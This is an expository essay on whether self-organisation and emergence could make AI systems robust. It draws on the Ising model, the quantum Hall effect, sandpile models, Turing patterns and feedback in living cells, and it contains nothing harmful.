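# Emergence and self-organisation as a route to robust artificial intelligence

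## The proposal and the terms it uses

Self-organising artificial intelligence is an approach to building AI systems from many simple parts that respond only to their neighbours, with no part in charge of the whole. The idea comes from nature, where an ant colony keeps foraging when individual ants die, and an animal embryo grows from a single cell into a body without a blueprint of the finished shape. Researchers who work on the approach hope that artificial systems organised this way will also keep working when parts fail or circumstances change.

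The proposal starts from a weakness of neural networks, the technology behind most current AI. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which are set by training. In the basic procedure, a program feeds the network examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error (gradient descent). After many rounds, the network performs well on inputs that resemble its examples. The procedure does not guarantee sensible behaviour on other inputs, and sometimes a tiny difference causes a failure. Hornischer (2026), in *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, gives the notorious case of an image classifier that labels a stop sign as a speed-limit sign after someone puts a small sticker on the stop sign. Another classifier seems to recognise cows perfectly but fails on cows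 away from pasture, because it learned in training to rely on the grass.

Sebastian Risi (2021), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence is Self-Organizing and Self-Assembling*, contrasts the fragility of AI systems with the resilience of living things. His examples include programs that play the video game Breakout but fail when a few pixels on the screen change, and a simulated footballer that could no longer play when its opponent used the unfamiliar strategy of throwing itself to the ground. A salamander, by contrast, can regrow a lost tail. Risi argues that it needs no separate repair machinery because the process that built the tail can run again. He asks whether self-organisation could make neural networks similarly resilient, and is cautiously optimistic. He considers self-organisation "likely" a key ingredient of biological robustness, and names exposure to varied environments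 as another.

A year earlier, the online journal *Distill* had started a collection of articles on the same theme. Its introduction, *Thread: Differentiable Self-organizing Systems*, by Mordvintsev, Randazzo, Niklasson and colleagues (2020), opens with the question of how to construct robust, general-purpose self-organising systems. The proposed method is to choose a goal for the whole system and then use optimisation to find rules by which the individual parts achieve it. Ha and Tang (2021) make a similar case in *Collective Intelligence for Deep Learning*, contrasting the rigidity of current networks with the adaptability of collective behaviour in nature.

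### Emergence and self-organisation

Writers often treat emergence and self-organisation as synonyms. Emergence occurs when a system of many interacting parts develops large-scale properties that the parts lack and that an observer can describe without tracking each part. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, give the example of fluids. Simulating a fluid molecule by molecule requires the position and momentum of every particle, but with fluid dynamics physicists can predict its behaviour from a few bulk quantities such as mass and pressure. Replacing many microscopic variables with a few large-scale ones is called coarse-graining. Krakauer and colleagues require, as the minimum evidence for any claim of emergence, a coarse-grained description that is shorter and still predictive. They do not require the property to appear suddenly or surprise anyone,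 although much of the literature on language models uses the word in that sense.

Self-organisation is the formation of order through local interactions, with no central controller and no part that holds the plan. Foraging ants lay a scent as they walk and tend to follow the scent left by others, so a busy route draws more ants, who strengthen its scent. This is positive feedback, in which a change amplifies itself. Evaporation weakens the scent, which acts as negative feedback and lets the colony abandon a route that is no longer useful.

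A cellular automaton is a minimal version of such a system. It is a grid of cells in which one rule updates every cell based on its own state and the states of its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, the rule is a small neural network, which researchers train so that the grid as a whole produces a desired result, such as a picture that grows from a single cell.

Emergence and self-organisation can each occur without the other. De Wolf and Holvoet (2005), in *Emergence Versus Self-Organisation*, use a gas in a steady state as an example of emergence without self-organisation. Its volume is emergent because it is a property of the whole that results from attraction and repulsion between particles. But the gas does not organise itself, because its particles change places while the amount of structure stays the same. Their example of self-organisation without emergence is a team of programs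 that coordinate without outside control, each carrying a model of the behaviour the team should achieve. That behaviour is not new relative to the parts, since every program already contains a model of it.

This second case depends on a loose definition of self-organisation, which requires only that a system acquire and maintain its structure without external control. The team does not meet the stricter definition given above, because its members have the plan. Systems that do meet the stricter definition will nearly always also show emergence.

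The distinction matters in practice because the two concepts go with different kinds of robustness. De Wolf and Holvoet argue that an emergent property survives the loss or replacement of particular parts, as a flock survives when one bird leaves and another joins, while self-organisation lets a system maintain its order when its surroundings change. Risi takes his definition from a book by the biologist Scott Camazine and colleagues, and De Wolf and Holvoet name that book as one that defines emergence but calls it self-organisation. A system's tolerance of missing parts is not evidence that it will cope with new circumstances, but anyone who merges the two concepts can easily treat it as such.

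### What "robust" means

Robustness means that a specified property of a system persists under a specified class of disturbances. Lesne (2008), writing on living systems, likewise separates the question of what is robust from the question of what it is robust to.

A simulation by Albert, Jeong and Barabási, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, shows why both answers are necessary. They built networks of 10,000 nodes in which most nodes had only a few links and a small number had very many, a pattern also found in the Internet. They measured how well the nodes could communicate by the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. Removing 5 per cent of the nodes at random did not change this length, but removing the 5 per cent with the most links doubled it. The network is therefore robust to accidents but fragile under attack, and the statement that it "is robust"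 is neither true nor false unless it specifies the disturbance. It must also specify the property that is meant to survive. Under the same attack, the network did not break into isolated fragments until about 18 per cent of the nodes had gone, so at 5 per cent it was still robust if the only requirement was that it stay in one piece.

Albert and colleagues also ran the same tests on networks whose nodes all had roughly the same number of links. Removing nodes at random or in order of importance made no substantial difference in these networks, but even random losses steadily lengthened the paths between nodes. The uneven network tolerated accidental losses better, but the same unevenness made it vulnerable to deliberate attack.

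A claim that a system is robust also needs to specify how often the system must succeed. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) tested nine language models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers altered those steps partway through, let each model continue eight times from the altered text, and counted the correct final answers. Their weakest criterion requires one correct answer in eight, the middle one requires five, and the strictest requires all eight. By the middle criterion, the models withstood all seven kinds of alteration, and larger models did better than smaller ones. This counts against any blanket claim that trained networks are brittle, but it concerns damage to a model's written reasoning and has no bearing on stickers on stop signs.

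Some robust systems only tolerate damage, while others show self-correction, which means that the system's own dynamics detect and reverse errors while it runs. Physicists describe this using the concept of an attractor, a state or set of states to which a system returns after small disturbances. The bottom of a bowl is an attractor for a marble, which rolls back there after a gentle push but not after one that sends it over the rim. However, a system can return to a harmful attractor as dependably as to a useful one.

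### From the homeostat to trainable systems

The English philosopher G. H. Lewes used "emergent" in roughly its present sense in 1875, and the term "self-organising" seems to have first appeared in a 1947 paper by the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby. Ashby was then working on a related machine, the homeostat. He first mentioned it in his notebooks on 19 November 1946, according to the British Library (2016), and built it from military surplus parts.

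The homeostat consisted of four identical units, each with a suspended magnet that electric currents could deflect. The position of each magnet determined the current that its unit sent to the other three and back to itself. After a push, the magnets drifted back to the centre with some wirings, but with others they ran to the end of their range and stuck there. When a magnet stuck, a stepping switch changed its unit's connections to another setting that Ashby had drawn at random, and kept doing so until the magnets settled. Strix Research's *Ashby Design for a Brain*, a modern rewrite of his 1952 book, gives the number of possible wirings as 390,625, because each of the four units had 25 settings.

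The machine therefore dealt with disturbances at two speeds. Di Paolo (2006) distinguishes frequent small impulses, which a stable wiring absorbs, from occasional lasting changes to the system itself, which require a new wiring. Strix Research says that in the second case the homeostat adapted to constraints its designer had never specified. This is the earliest hardware evidence that local feedback can handle unforeseen changes, but it has obvious limits. The search was blind, so the time it took depended on what share of the wirings were stable, and Ashby himself had fixed which magnet positions were acceptable.

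Other founders of computing worked on related problems in the same years. John von Neumann devised cellular automata in the 1940s and later showed how to assemble a reliable computer from unreliable components. Alan Turing proposed in 1952 that chemicals that react and spread through a tissue could produce biological patterns. Progress then slowed because researchers lacked machines to run the models on. Gershenson (2024), in *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence*, credits the personal computer with reviving this work in the 1980s. Christopher Langton and others organised the first conference on artificial life at Los Alamos in 1987. Artificial life is the study of living systems through attempts to build systems with similar properties.

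Engineers followed, and by 2012 Frei and Di Marzo Serugendo could survey self-healing materials, robot swarms and software that manages itself in *The future of complexity engineering*. One open challenge they listed was controlling emergence, at least enough to assure that a system will avoid certain behaviour. Two years later Michael Rubenstein and colleagues had a thousand small robots assemble themselves into chosen shapes, but people still had to write the robots' rules.

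Writing local rules that produce a given global result is very hard, and researchers have long tried to have programs find them. Neural cellular automata date back to 1992. In 2017 Risi and colleagues evolved such rules by trial and selection, but the method struggled with targets as simple as a Nordic flag. In 2020 the first article in the *Distill* collection used gradient descent to train a neural cellular automaton to grow a picture and regrow it after damage. Since then, researchers have no longer had to devise the rules themselves or rely on slow evolutionary search.

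### The argument in five premises

The case for self-organisation as a route to robust AI comes down to five claims, each of which needs the ones before it.

1. Physical and living systems keep their large-scale order though their parts fail.
2. They do so because the order arises from local interaction and feedback, often at several levels (in an animal, for example, among molecules, cells and organs).
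3. Designers can build the same organisation into artificial systems, or train systems to acquire it.
4. Systems built in this way would withstand the disturbances that matter for AI, including unforeseen and hostile ones.
5. It is possible to establish that they do.

In his essay, Risi affirms the first three and hopes for the fourth. He does not claim the fifth, and he counts unpredictability among the drawbacks of self-organising systems, which he says are also less efficient, harder to control and harder to train.

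The second premise supports the third only indirectly. Krakauer and colleagues distinguish order that comes from simple, near-identical parts under simple rules, as in physics and chemistry, from order that a system extracts from a complicated environment by evolving or learning. Training adjusts each component of a system individually, so little of the system's structure forms spontaneously the way a crystal's does. A trained neural cellular automaton has no controller while it runs, but a person chose the target picture, and training fitted the cells' shared rule to it. Trained systems are therefore more like organisms, which evolution has shaped, than like crystals or gases.

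The disturbances change at the fourth premise. Natural systems are considered robust largely because they cope with wear, injury and the loss of parts. An AI system may also face adversarial inputs, which somebody has chosen to make it fail, and the networks of Albert and colleagues show that a system can tolerate the loss of parts and still be acutely vulnerable to deliberate attack. An AI system should also cope with unforeseen disturbances. Sussman (2007), in *Building Robust Systems*, calls a system robust if it behaves acceptably in more situations than its designers anticipated, but nobody can list those extra situations in advance and test them one by one.

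On the fifth premise, Gershenson argues that interactions generate information that was not present at the start, so often the only way to learn what a system will do is to run it. He allows an exception where the context is narrow enough for someone to work through the possibilities exhaustively, or at least systematically. If the problem then changes, the knowledge gained may be out of date.

Hornischer proves a different kind of limit. Suppose a model counts as robust in some behaviour only if, whenever it shows that behaviour on one input, it also shows it on every realistic input within a fixed distance ε. Suppose too that any realistic input can be gradually changed into any other while staying realistic throughout. Now take an image that the model labels as the digit 2 and another that it does not. A chain of realistic images connects them, each less than ε from the next. If the labelling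 is robust, the label carries over from each image to the next, including the last, which by assumption does not have it. So only behaviour shown on every realistic input, or on none, can be robust in this sense, and a classifier that behaves this way would be useless. Hornischer therefore weakens the condition. Letting ε vary between inputs removes the contradiction, but he thinks this guarantees too little and that a probabilistic notion, which smooths out the sharp cut-off at ε, is a better start.

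## Emergent order in physics

The argument's first premise is that physical systems keep their large-scale order even when their parts fail. Physicists can check this exactly for the Ising model, a simplified magnet. Wilhelm Lenz proposed it in 1920, and his student Ernst Ising solved the one-dimensional version (*A model project for reproducible papers*, 2014).

### The Ising magnet

In two dimensions, the model is a square grid with a tiny magnet, or spin, at every site. Each spin points up (+1) or down (−1) and interacts only with its four nearest neighbours. A pair of neighbours has energy −J if they point the same way and +J if they point opposite ways, where J is a positive constant. At temperature T, an arrangement of spins with total energy E occurs with a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. At low temperatures, arrangements in which neighbours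 point the same way are therefore much more likely than others. At high temperatures, energy has little effect on the probability, and because most arrangements are jumbled, the grid is usually jumbled.

The magnetisation m, the average of all the spins, is enough to tell the two situations apart. It is 1 if every spin points up and about 0 if half of them point down. Physicists call a quantity that distinguishes the phases of a system an order parameter. At a phase transition, the order parameter becomes nonzero or falls to zero as the temperature crosses a critical value.

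Lars Onsager solved the two-dimensional model in 1944. The transition comes where sinh(2J/kT) = 1, with sinh x short for (e^x − e^(−x))/2. In units of J/k, the critical temperature is therefore

T_c = 2/ln(1 + √2) ≈ 2.269.

The magnetisation took longer. Baxter (2011), in *Onsager and Kaufman's calculation of the spontaneous magnetization of the Ising model*, recounts that Onsager silenced a conference at Cornell in August 1948 by writing the formula on the blackboard. He and Bruria Kaufman never published their derivation, and C. N. Yang published the first one in 1952. Below the critical temperature,

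m = [1 − sinh(2J/kT)^(−4)]^(1/8),

and above it m is zero.

At T = 2.0, for example, 2J/kT is 1 and sinh 1 is about 1.175. Its fourth power is 1.907, whose reciprocal is 0.524. That leaves 0.476 in the brackets, and the eighth root gives m ≈ 0.911. If a share p of the spins points against the majority, then m = 1 − 2p, so p is about 4.4 per cent. Individual spins keep flipping, so the spins in this minority change from moment to moment, but the majority persists.

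| Temperature (J/k) | Magnetisation | Spins pointing the wrong way |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.999 | 0.04% |
| 1.5 | 0.986 | 0.7% |
| 2.0 | 0.911 | 4.4% |
| 2.2 | 0.785 | 11% |
| 2.26 | 0.613 | 19% |
| 2.27 | 0 | 50% |

The order is therefore robust to a substantial rate of error, but it collapses late and suddenly. Less than half a per cent below the critical temperature, four spins in five still agree, so the magnetisation alone gives little warning. It drops to exactly zero only in the idealised case of an infinite grid. In a simulation of a million spins, *Accurate Monte Carlo critical exponents for Ising lattices* found that the finite size blurred the transition only within about 0.002 of the critical temperature.

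### Why the order lasts

Reversing every spin leaves the energy unchanged, so the rules favour neither up nor down. Below the critical temperature, the magnet still settles into one of the two, which is called spontaneous symmetry breaking. A finite magnet can reverse by chance, but *Emergent electrostatics in planar XY spin models* (Faulkner, 2024) explains that the typical waiting time grows without limit as the number of spins increases, at least if spins flip one at a time. Each of the two magnetised states is therefore an attractor.

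Order survives below the critical temperature because large errors take a lot of energy. Suppose a square patch with L spins on each side flips against the majority. Each pair of neighbours across its edge then points in opposite directions, which adds 2J of energy per pair, or 8JL in all. A patch ten spins wide takes 80J, so heat rarely produces one. A spin at the corner of the patch has two neighbours inside and two outside, so it can flip back without any change in energy, and patches tend to wear away from their corners. This is a very simple form of self-correction. It fails above the critical temperature because longer edges can take many more shapes, and the number of shapes then outweighs the extra energy they need.

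In a one-dimensional chain, a run of wrong spins raises the energy by 4J however long it is, because only its two ends touch the majority. No energy difference makes long runs rarer or shrinks them, so the chain has no lasting magnetisation at any temperature above absolute zero. The spins and their interaction are the same as in the grid and only the number of neighbours differs, so local interaction is not enough to produce robust order.

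Even in two dimensions, the magnetisation depends on how the grid's edges are joined. *Condensation of Fluctuations in the Ising Model* (Fierro, Coniglio and Zannetti, 2019) describes simulations of a grid of 64 by 64 spins whose opposite edges were joined. With ordinary joins, the grid magnetised below the critical temperature. The interaction was then reversed along one of the two seams, so that neighbours across it had lower energy if they pointed in opposite directions. This changed 64 of the grid's 8,192 bonds, less than 1 per cent, but no arrangement of spins could now give every bond its lower energy. The grid split into an up region and a down region with a wandering boundary between them, and over time the magnetisation drifted through its whole range and averaged zero. Most neighbours still pointed the same way, so the order was robust only locally.

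A weak external magnetic field can also reverse the magnetisation, because it pushes every spin in the same direction. If the field opposes the magnetisation, it lowers the energy of a large enough patch of reversed spins by more than the patch's edge raises it. The patch then grows until it fills the magnet. Toom's rule, a cellular automaton discussed later, can withstand such a bias.

### Coarse-graining and universality

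Coarse-graining works if the microscopic details it discards do not help to predict the system. The renormalisation group, which Kenneth Wilson developed in the early 1970s, is a method for finding out which details those are. It repeats one operation:

1. Remove some of the spins, for instance every second one, by summing over both of their possible values.
2. Find the interaction between the remaining spins that reproduces their statistics.
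3. Shrink the picture so that the remaining spins are as close together as the original ones.
4. Start again with the new interaction.

The chain is simple enough to work through. Let K = J/kT, which measures the strength of the interaction relative to heat. A spin between neighbours a and b contributes e^(K(a+b)) to the sum if it points up and e^(−K(a+b)) if it points down. The total is e^(2K) + e^(−2K), or 2 cosh 2K, if a and b agree, and 2 if they disagree. A direct interaction of strength K′ between a and b would make agreement more likely by a factor of e^(2K′). The two descriptions match if

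e^(2K′) = cosh 2K.

Starting from K = 1, K falls to 0.66, 0.35, 0.11 and then 0.01. At larger and larger scales, the spins look more and more independent, as they would at a very high temperature, which confirms that the chain has no large-scale order.

In two dimensions the same operation creates new interactions between more distant spins, so researchers have to approximate. With each repetition, the interactions grow stronger below the critical temperature and weaker above it. *Monte Carlo without Chains* (2008) uses this difference to locate the transition. At the critical temperature, the interactions approach a fixed point, a set of values that the operation leaves unchanged.

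Near the fixed point, most differences between one material and another shrink at every step. Physicists call them irrelevant. A few relevant quantities grow instead, and for a magnet these are the distance from the critical temperature and the outside field. Materials that differ only in irrelevant ways therefore behave alike near the transition, which is what physicists mean by universality. For the two-dimensional Ising magnet, let t be the distance below the critical temperature as a fraction of that temperature. Doubling the scale doubles t, and close to the transition the magnetisation obeys

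m(t) = 2^(−1/8) × m(2t).

The magnetisation m is therefore proportional to t^(1/8), where t is the distance to the transition. Halving t lowers m by only about 8 per cent, so m falls steeply only very close to the transition.

*A brief account of the Ising and Ising-like models* (2015) confirms that the exponent is 1/8 for any two-dimensional lattice. The simulation of a million spins gave 0.1242 ± 0.0008. The exponent depends on the number of dimensions, and in three dimensions it is about 0.327.

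Universality does not extend to the critical temperature. In the version of the model that Baxter describes, the horizontal and vertical interactions can have different strengths, J and J′, and the transition occurs when sinh(2J/kT) × sinh(2J′/kT) = 1. If J′ is half of J, the critical temperature falls from 2.269 to about 1.641, but the exponent is still 1/8. We can therefore ignore most of the microscopic details when predicting how the order disappears, but not when predicting the temperature at which it disappears.

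Coarse-graining can also discard too much detail. A common shortcut, the mean-field approximation, replaces the neighbours of each spin with the average of the whole system. *An Introduction to Monte Carlo Simulation of Statistical physics Problem* gives its prediction for the critical temperature, which in units of J/k is the number of neighbours. For the square grid, this is 4 instead of the correct 2.269. For the chain, it is 2, so the approximation predicts order below that temperature, although the chain never orders above absolute zero.

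### Anderson, Laughlin and Pines

The best-known statement of what such transitions mean for science is *More Is Different*, an essay by the physicist Philip Anderson (1972). Anderson accepts that all ordinary matter obeys the same simple laws, but denies that scientists can therefore reconstruct the world from them. One of his examples is superconductivity, which physicists took thirty years to explain after they had all the fundamental laws they needed.

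Anderson uses a series of molecules to show how size changes behaviour. In ammonia, a nitrogen atom sits on one side of a triangle of hydrogen atoms and passes through to the other side about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide is twice as heavy and inverts in the same way at a tenth of that rate. Nobody has observed the still heavier phosphorus trifluoride inverting at a measurable rate, and a sugar molecule of about 40 atoms never does. In some crystals, the positive and negative charges are slightly displaced from each other. The opposite displacement has exactly the same energy, but a spontaneous switch to it would take longer than the age of the universe. As with the two states of the Ising magnet, an arrangement that lasts only briefly in a small system becomes permanent in a large one.

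Anderson also connects broken symmetry with rigidity. The atoms in a crystal have lower energy if they keep fixed positions relative to one another, so pushing on one end moves the whole body. This supports the second premise for solid matter. He is much more cautious about extending the idea, and allows that there may be no useful parallel between complexity in simple physical systems and in living or cultural ones.

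Laughlin and Pines (2000), in *The Theory of Everything*, use the term "protectorate" for a stable state of matter whose low-energy properties depend only on a general organising principle. Their simple example is sound in a crystal. Any crystalline solid carries sound because its atoms form a regular lattice, so measuring the sound reveals little about the atoms. They conclude that exact large-scale effects of this kind cannot be deduced from the microscopic equations, which nobody can solve accurately for more than about ten particles.

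That conclusion is stronger than their evidence. Ferromagnetism is on their list of protectorates, yet Onsager and Yang deduced the magnetisation of a model magnet from the energies of its spin pairs. The model is far simpler than the full quantum equations, but it shows that a property can be both emergent and deducible. The dispute between weak and strong emergence, discussed later, is about whether this is true of emergent properties in general. The case for robustness depends only on their other claim, that such properties are insensitive to microscopic detail.

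The quantum Hall effect is the strongest evidence for this insensitivity. When a current flows along a very cold, thin conducting layer in a strong magnetic field, a voltage appears across the layer, and the ratio of this voltage to the current is called the Hall resistance. As the field changes, the resistance has plateaus at the values h/(ie²), where h is Planck's constant, e is the charge of the electron and i is a whole number. These values do not depend on the size, shape or purity of the sample.

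Laughlin and Pines attribute the exactness to localisation. Impurities trap some of the electrons, and trapped electrons carry no current across the sample. A small change in the field changes the number of trapped electrons but not the contribution of those that carry the current, so the resistance stays constant. A moderate amount of disorder helps here, because without trapped electrons there would be no broad plateau.

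Janssen, Williams and colleagues (2012), in *Precision comparison of the quantum Hall effect in graphene and gallium arsenide*, tested whether the quantised Hall resistance depends on the material. Graphene is a single layer of carbon atoms, and its electrons behave very differently from those in gallium arsenide, a conventional semiconductor. The resistances of the two materials agreed within an uncertainty of 8.7 parts in 100 billion. The graphene device was about two years old, and repeated rewiring had damaged some of its contacts. Its resistance plateau extended over at least 4 tesla of magnetic field. As Janssen and colleagues point out, agreement between two materials does not prove that the formula for the resistance is exact, but it makes a hidden dependence on the material less likely.

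The protection has limits. The Hall resistance departed from its exact value as soon as the graphene developed a measurable resistance along the direction of the current. Warming the device caused this, and a current above the breakdown value of about 500 microamperes at 14 tesla would also cause it. Few materials meet the requirements for precise measurement.

A related effect, the quantum anomalous Hall effect, needs no external magnetic field but is much more delicate. Huáng, Boland and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum anomalous Hall effect for metrology*, explain that the current flows along the edge of the material in a state that withstands disturbances, but the interior has no such protection. If the interior conducts even slightly, current leaks through it and spoils the result, so the protected edge state does not make the whole device robust. Measurements without an external field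 have reached the precision needed for metrology only within a fraction of a degree of absolute zero and at currents below 100 nanoamperes, while ordinary quantum Hall standards routinely run at more than a hundred times that current.

### Order that depends on a flow of energy

A magnet at a steady temperature stays magnetised without a supply of energy, but other kinds of order last only while energy flows through them. When a thin layer of oil is heated from below, the heat at first passes upwards without moving the liquid. Above a certain temperature difference, warm oil rises and cooler oil sinks, forming a regular pattern of convection cells. *AHaH Computing*, a paper on brain-like hardware, lists these cells alongside tornadoes and rivers as examples of self-organisation in non-living matter.

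The onset of convection depends on a single number, the Rayleigh number, which compares buoyancy with the viscosity and heat conduction that oppose it. Between two rigid plates, convection starts when this number reaches about 1,708. The number is proportional to the temperature difference and to the cube of the depth, so a layer half as deep needs eight times the temperature difference. This is another example of coarse-graining, because the molecules matter only through a few bulk properties of the liquid.

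Ilya Prigogine, who won the 1977 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, used the term dissipative structures for patterns that need a steady supply of energy, such as convection cells in heated oil. They can be very tolerant of disturbances to their parts. The molecules keep moving, and if someone stirs the oil, the cells form again, though not necessarily in the same places. But if the heat is turned off, the pattern disappears, even if every molecule is intact. Living things also need a steady supply of energy, so convection is a closer analogy for them than a magnet or a crystal, which can keep its order without one.

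### Sandpiles and avalanches

In 1987 Per Bak, Chao Tang and Kurt Wiesenfeld described a system whose order makes large disruptions inevitable. Their sandpile model is a cellular automaton, a grid in which each cell holds some number of grains. A cell with four or more grains topples, passing one to each of its four neighbours, and grains that cross the edge are lost. New grains drop onto the grid one at a time, each only after the toppling has stopped.

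In a three-by-three grid with three grains in each cell, adding one grain to the central cell makes it topple, which brings the four cells beside it to four grains each. These topple in turn and overload the corners, as well as the centre for a second time. In total, ten topplings occur and twelve of the 28 grains leave the grid. If the central cell had started with two grains, the extra grain would have caused no topplings.

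On a large grid, the sandpile builds up until some added grains have no effect while others set off avalanches across the entire grid. Small avalanches are common and large ones rare, but there is no typical size, and only the grid limits how large they can get. An Ising magnet shows fluctuations of every size only when an experimenter sets it precisely to its critical temperature, whereas the sandpile reaches its critical state from any starting arrangement. Bak and his colleagues therefore called the phenomenon self-organised criticality.

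The sandpile's critical state is an attractor, and the statistics of its avalanches persist under considerable changes to the model. The sandpile could therefore be called robust in its statistics, but no particular part of it can be relied on to stay in place, because one grain can bring it down. The pile then builds up towards the next collapse, which makes it a clear example of a system that reliably returns to an undesirable state.

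Researchers are unsure how often real systems behave this way. They have proposed self-organised criticality to explain earthquakes, forest fires and brain activity, but they do not agree on what conditions generally produce it. In 1996 Vidar Frette and colleagues tested the idea with piles of rice. Long grains produced avalanches of the predicted kind, but rounder grains did not, so grain shape, a microscopic detail, mattered more than the theory had suggested.

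### The disturbances that matter

The physical evidence supports the first premise only for particular disturbances. An Ising magnet on a grid tolerates many independent errors, because they largely cancel out and its dynamics remove the rest. The quantum Hall resistance tolerates impurities, and convection cells tolerate the constant replacement of their molecules. In each case, the disturbance changes details that the large-scale description can leave out. Heat, an opposing field, a reversed seam or a loss of power acts on conditions that the description must include, and the order has no general protection against these disturbances.

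Emergence alone therefore does not imply robustness. A large-scale description can predict a sudden collapse or avalanches of every size just as well as it predicts lasting order. Robustness also requires a mechanism that stops errors from growing, such as the extra energy of a patch's edge. A system of interacting parts can lack such a mechanism, as the one-dimensional chain does.

Disturbances that push all the parts in the same direction are a particular concern for artificial systems. Random faults in a large collective may cancel out, much as misaligned spins do in a magnet. But if every part follows the same rule, an input that misleads one part may mislead many others in the same way, and their errors will add up. An attacker who can choose the disturbance has good reason to look for one of this kind.

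## Robust order in living things

Whereas a magnet has to preserve only one large-scale quantity, its magnetisation, an animal has to preserve an elaborate shape while its cells die and new ones replace them. It first has to build that shape from an egg in which almost none of it is visible. Biologists have identified several mechanisms that make this possible. Most of them protect against some disturbances but increase sensitivity to others.

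### How a uniform tissue forms a pattern

In a 1952 paper, Alan Turing proposed how stripes or spots could arise in a tissue whose cells all start out alike. His explanation involved diffusion, which was surprising because diffusion usually evens out differences, as when a drop of ink disperses in water.

*Periodic pattern formation during embryonic development* describes an easier-to-follow version of Turing's mechanism, developed by Alfred Gierer and Hans Meinhardt, who were initially unaware of his work. An activator stimulates its own production and that of an inhibitor, which suppresses the activator. If one cell happens to contain slightly more activator than its neighbours, it makes more of both substances. The inhibitor diffuses faster than the activator, so too little stays in the cell to stop the activator from building up, but enough reaches the surrounding cells to suppress the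 activator there. Further away, the inhibitor thins out and another peak can form, so the tissue ends up with peaks at regular intervals.

Tyson (2026), in *Revisiting Turing's Chemical Basis of Morphogenesis*, sets out the exact conditions. Let x and y be small deviations from the uniform concentrations of two substances, of which y amplifies itself. Without diffusion, x changes at the rate ax + by and y at the rate cx + dy, where a is negative and d is positive. The uniform state recovers from a disturbance that affects all cells equally if a + d < 0 and ad − bc > 0. If x diffuses with constant μ and y with constant ν, the same state is nevertheless unstable to ripples of certain wavelengths when

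aν + dμ > 2√(μν(ad − bc)).

Since a + d is negative, a is larger in size than d, so the left side can be positive only if ν is smaller than μ. The self-amplifying substance therefore has to diffuse more slowly than the other.

Turing's numerical example has, very nearly, a = −32, b = −25, c = 32, d = 24, μ = 1 and ν = 0.5. Both sides of the inequality then equal 8, so the uniform state is on the edge of instability. Tyson found that small ripples do not grow in this example, although a large disturbance of a suitable wavelength still produces stripes. Raising two of the reaction rates by about a fifth makes the uniform state unstable, and lowering them by about as much makes it stable. A Turing pattern therefore requires suitable rates as well as local interaction.

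The rates determine the spacing of the peaks but not their positions. If something erased part of the pattern, the same reactions would rebuild it with the usual spacing, perhaps in different places. A larger tissue would have more stripes rather than wider ones, which is a problem for any organ that needs a fixed number of parts. Lewis Wolpert's rival theory of positional information avoids this problem. In his theory, the concentration of a substance falls along the tissue, and each cell develops according to the concentration around it.

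MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems* reports on a mathematical model by Ila Fiete's group in which a smooth gradient combined with local competition produces sharply separated modules. The number of modules stays the same when the system grows or shrinks. The group applied the model to grid cells, which help animals navigate, and derived testable predictions about the spacing of grid-cell modules.

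### Feedback and its price

Once a pattern or a chemical balance exists, cells maintain it largely through negative feedback, in which a deviation triggers a response that reduces it. Khammash (2016), in *An engineering viewpoint on biological robustness*, compares cells with the telephone amplifiers of the 1920s, whose amplification drifted so much that somebody had to readjust them every hour. In 1927 the engineer Harold Black fixed this by subtracting a fraction of the output from the input. If the amplifier multiplies its input by A and the fraction is β, the overall amplification is A/(1 + Aβ). With β at 0.01, halving A from 100,000 to 50,000 changes the overall amplification only from 99.9 to 99.8. It depends almost entirely on β, which is set by two reliable resistors.

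Many genes have a similar circuit, in which a protein suppresses the gene that produces it. In Khammash's model of such a gene, a small increase in the production rate raises the protein level by the same percentage without feedback, but by only 0.22 times that percentage with it. However, feedback makes the level sensitive to how steeply the protein's concentration affects the gene, so that a 1 per cent change in this steepness changes the level by about 2 per cent. This trade-off is usually worthwhile because the steepness depends on how the protein molecules bind together, which hardly varies during a cell's life.

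Simple feedback of this kind leaves a small error, because the error is what drives the correction. Integral feedback removes this error by adding it up over time, so the correction keeps growing until the error is zero. This appears to explain how swimming bacteria adapt to nutrients. After the concentration changes, the rate at which they tumble and change direction returns exactly to its earlier value, and they can respond to the next change whatever the concentration.

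Feedback can also make a system less robust to some disturbances. In a model of stem cells that replace lost tissue, Khammash shows that feedback smooths out slow fluctuations in the rate of loss but amplifies somewhat faster ones, and that strengthening it increases both effects. Control engineers call this trade-off conservation of robustness. Similarly, experiments found that yeast cells cope with a steadily rising salt concentration, but their growth slows severely when the concentration oscillates at a particular frequency.

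The total amount of robustness is fixed for a given circuit, but changing the circuit can increase it. In Khammash's model, the tissue withstands fluctuations much better overall when the stem cells have a third option, such as becoming another type of cell. *Cell Lineages and the Logic of Proliferative Control* concludes that control means managing fragility by shifting it to more reliable quantities or to outputs where errors do less harm.

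### Spare parts and substitutes

Redundancy means having several copies of a part. If each copy fails one time in a hundred and the failures are independent, two copies fail together only one time in ten thousand. But failures of identical parts are often not independent, because whatever disables one is likely to disable the other. Degeneracy, in which different parts can do the same job, offers some protection against shared causes of failure.

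*Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (Pezzulo and Levin, 2026) describes experiments that produced newts with extra copies of the genome in their cells. The cells grew larger to match, but the animals stayed the normal size. In cross-section, a newt's kidney tubule normally consists of eight to ten cells around a central channel. With larger cells, fewer of them formed the same structure, and when the cells were extremely large, a single cell bent around to form the channel. The usual tubule depends on communication between cells, whereas the one-cell version depends on the bending of a cell's internal skeleton, so development reached the normal anatomy by a different mechanism.

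However, new parts also bring new weaknesses. *Degeneracy*, a 2010 paper on the links between robustness and complexity, argues that evolution can still favour an extra part if the conditions it protects against are more frequent and damaging than those it makes dangerous.

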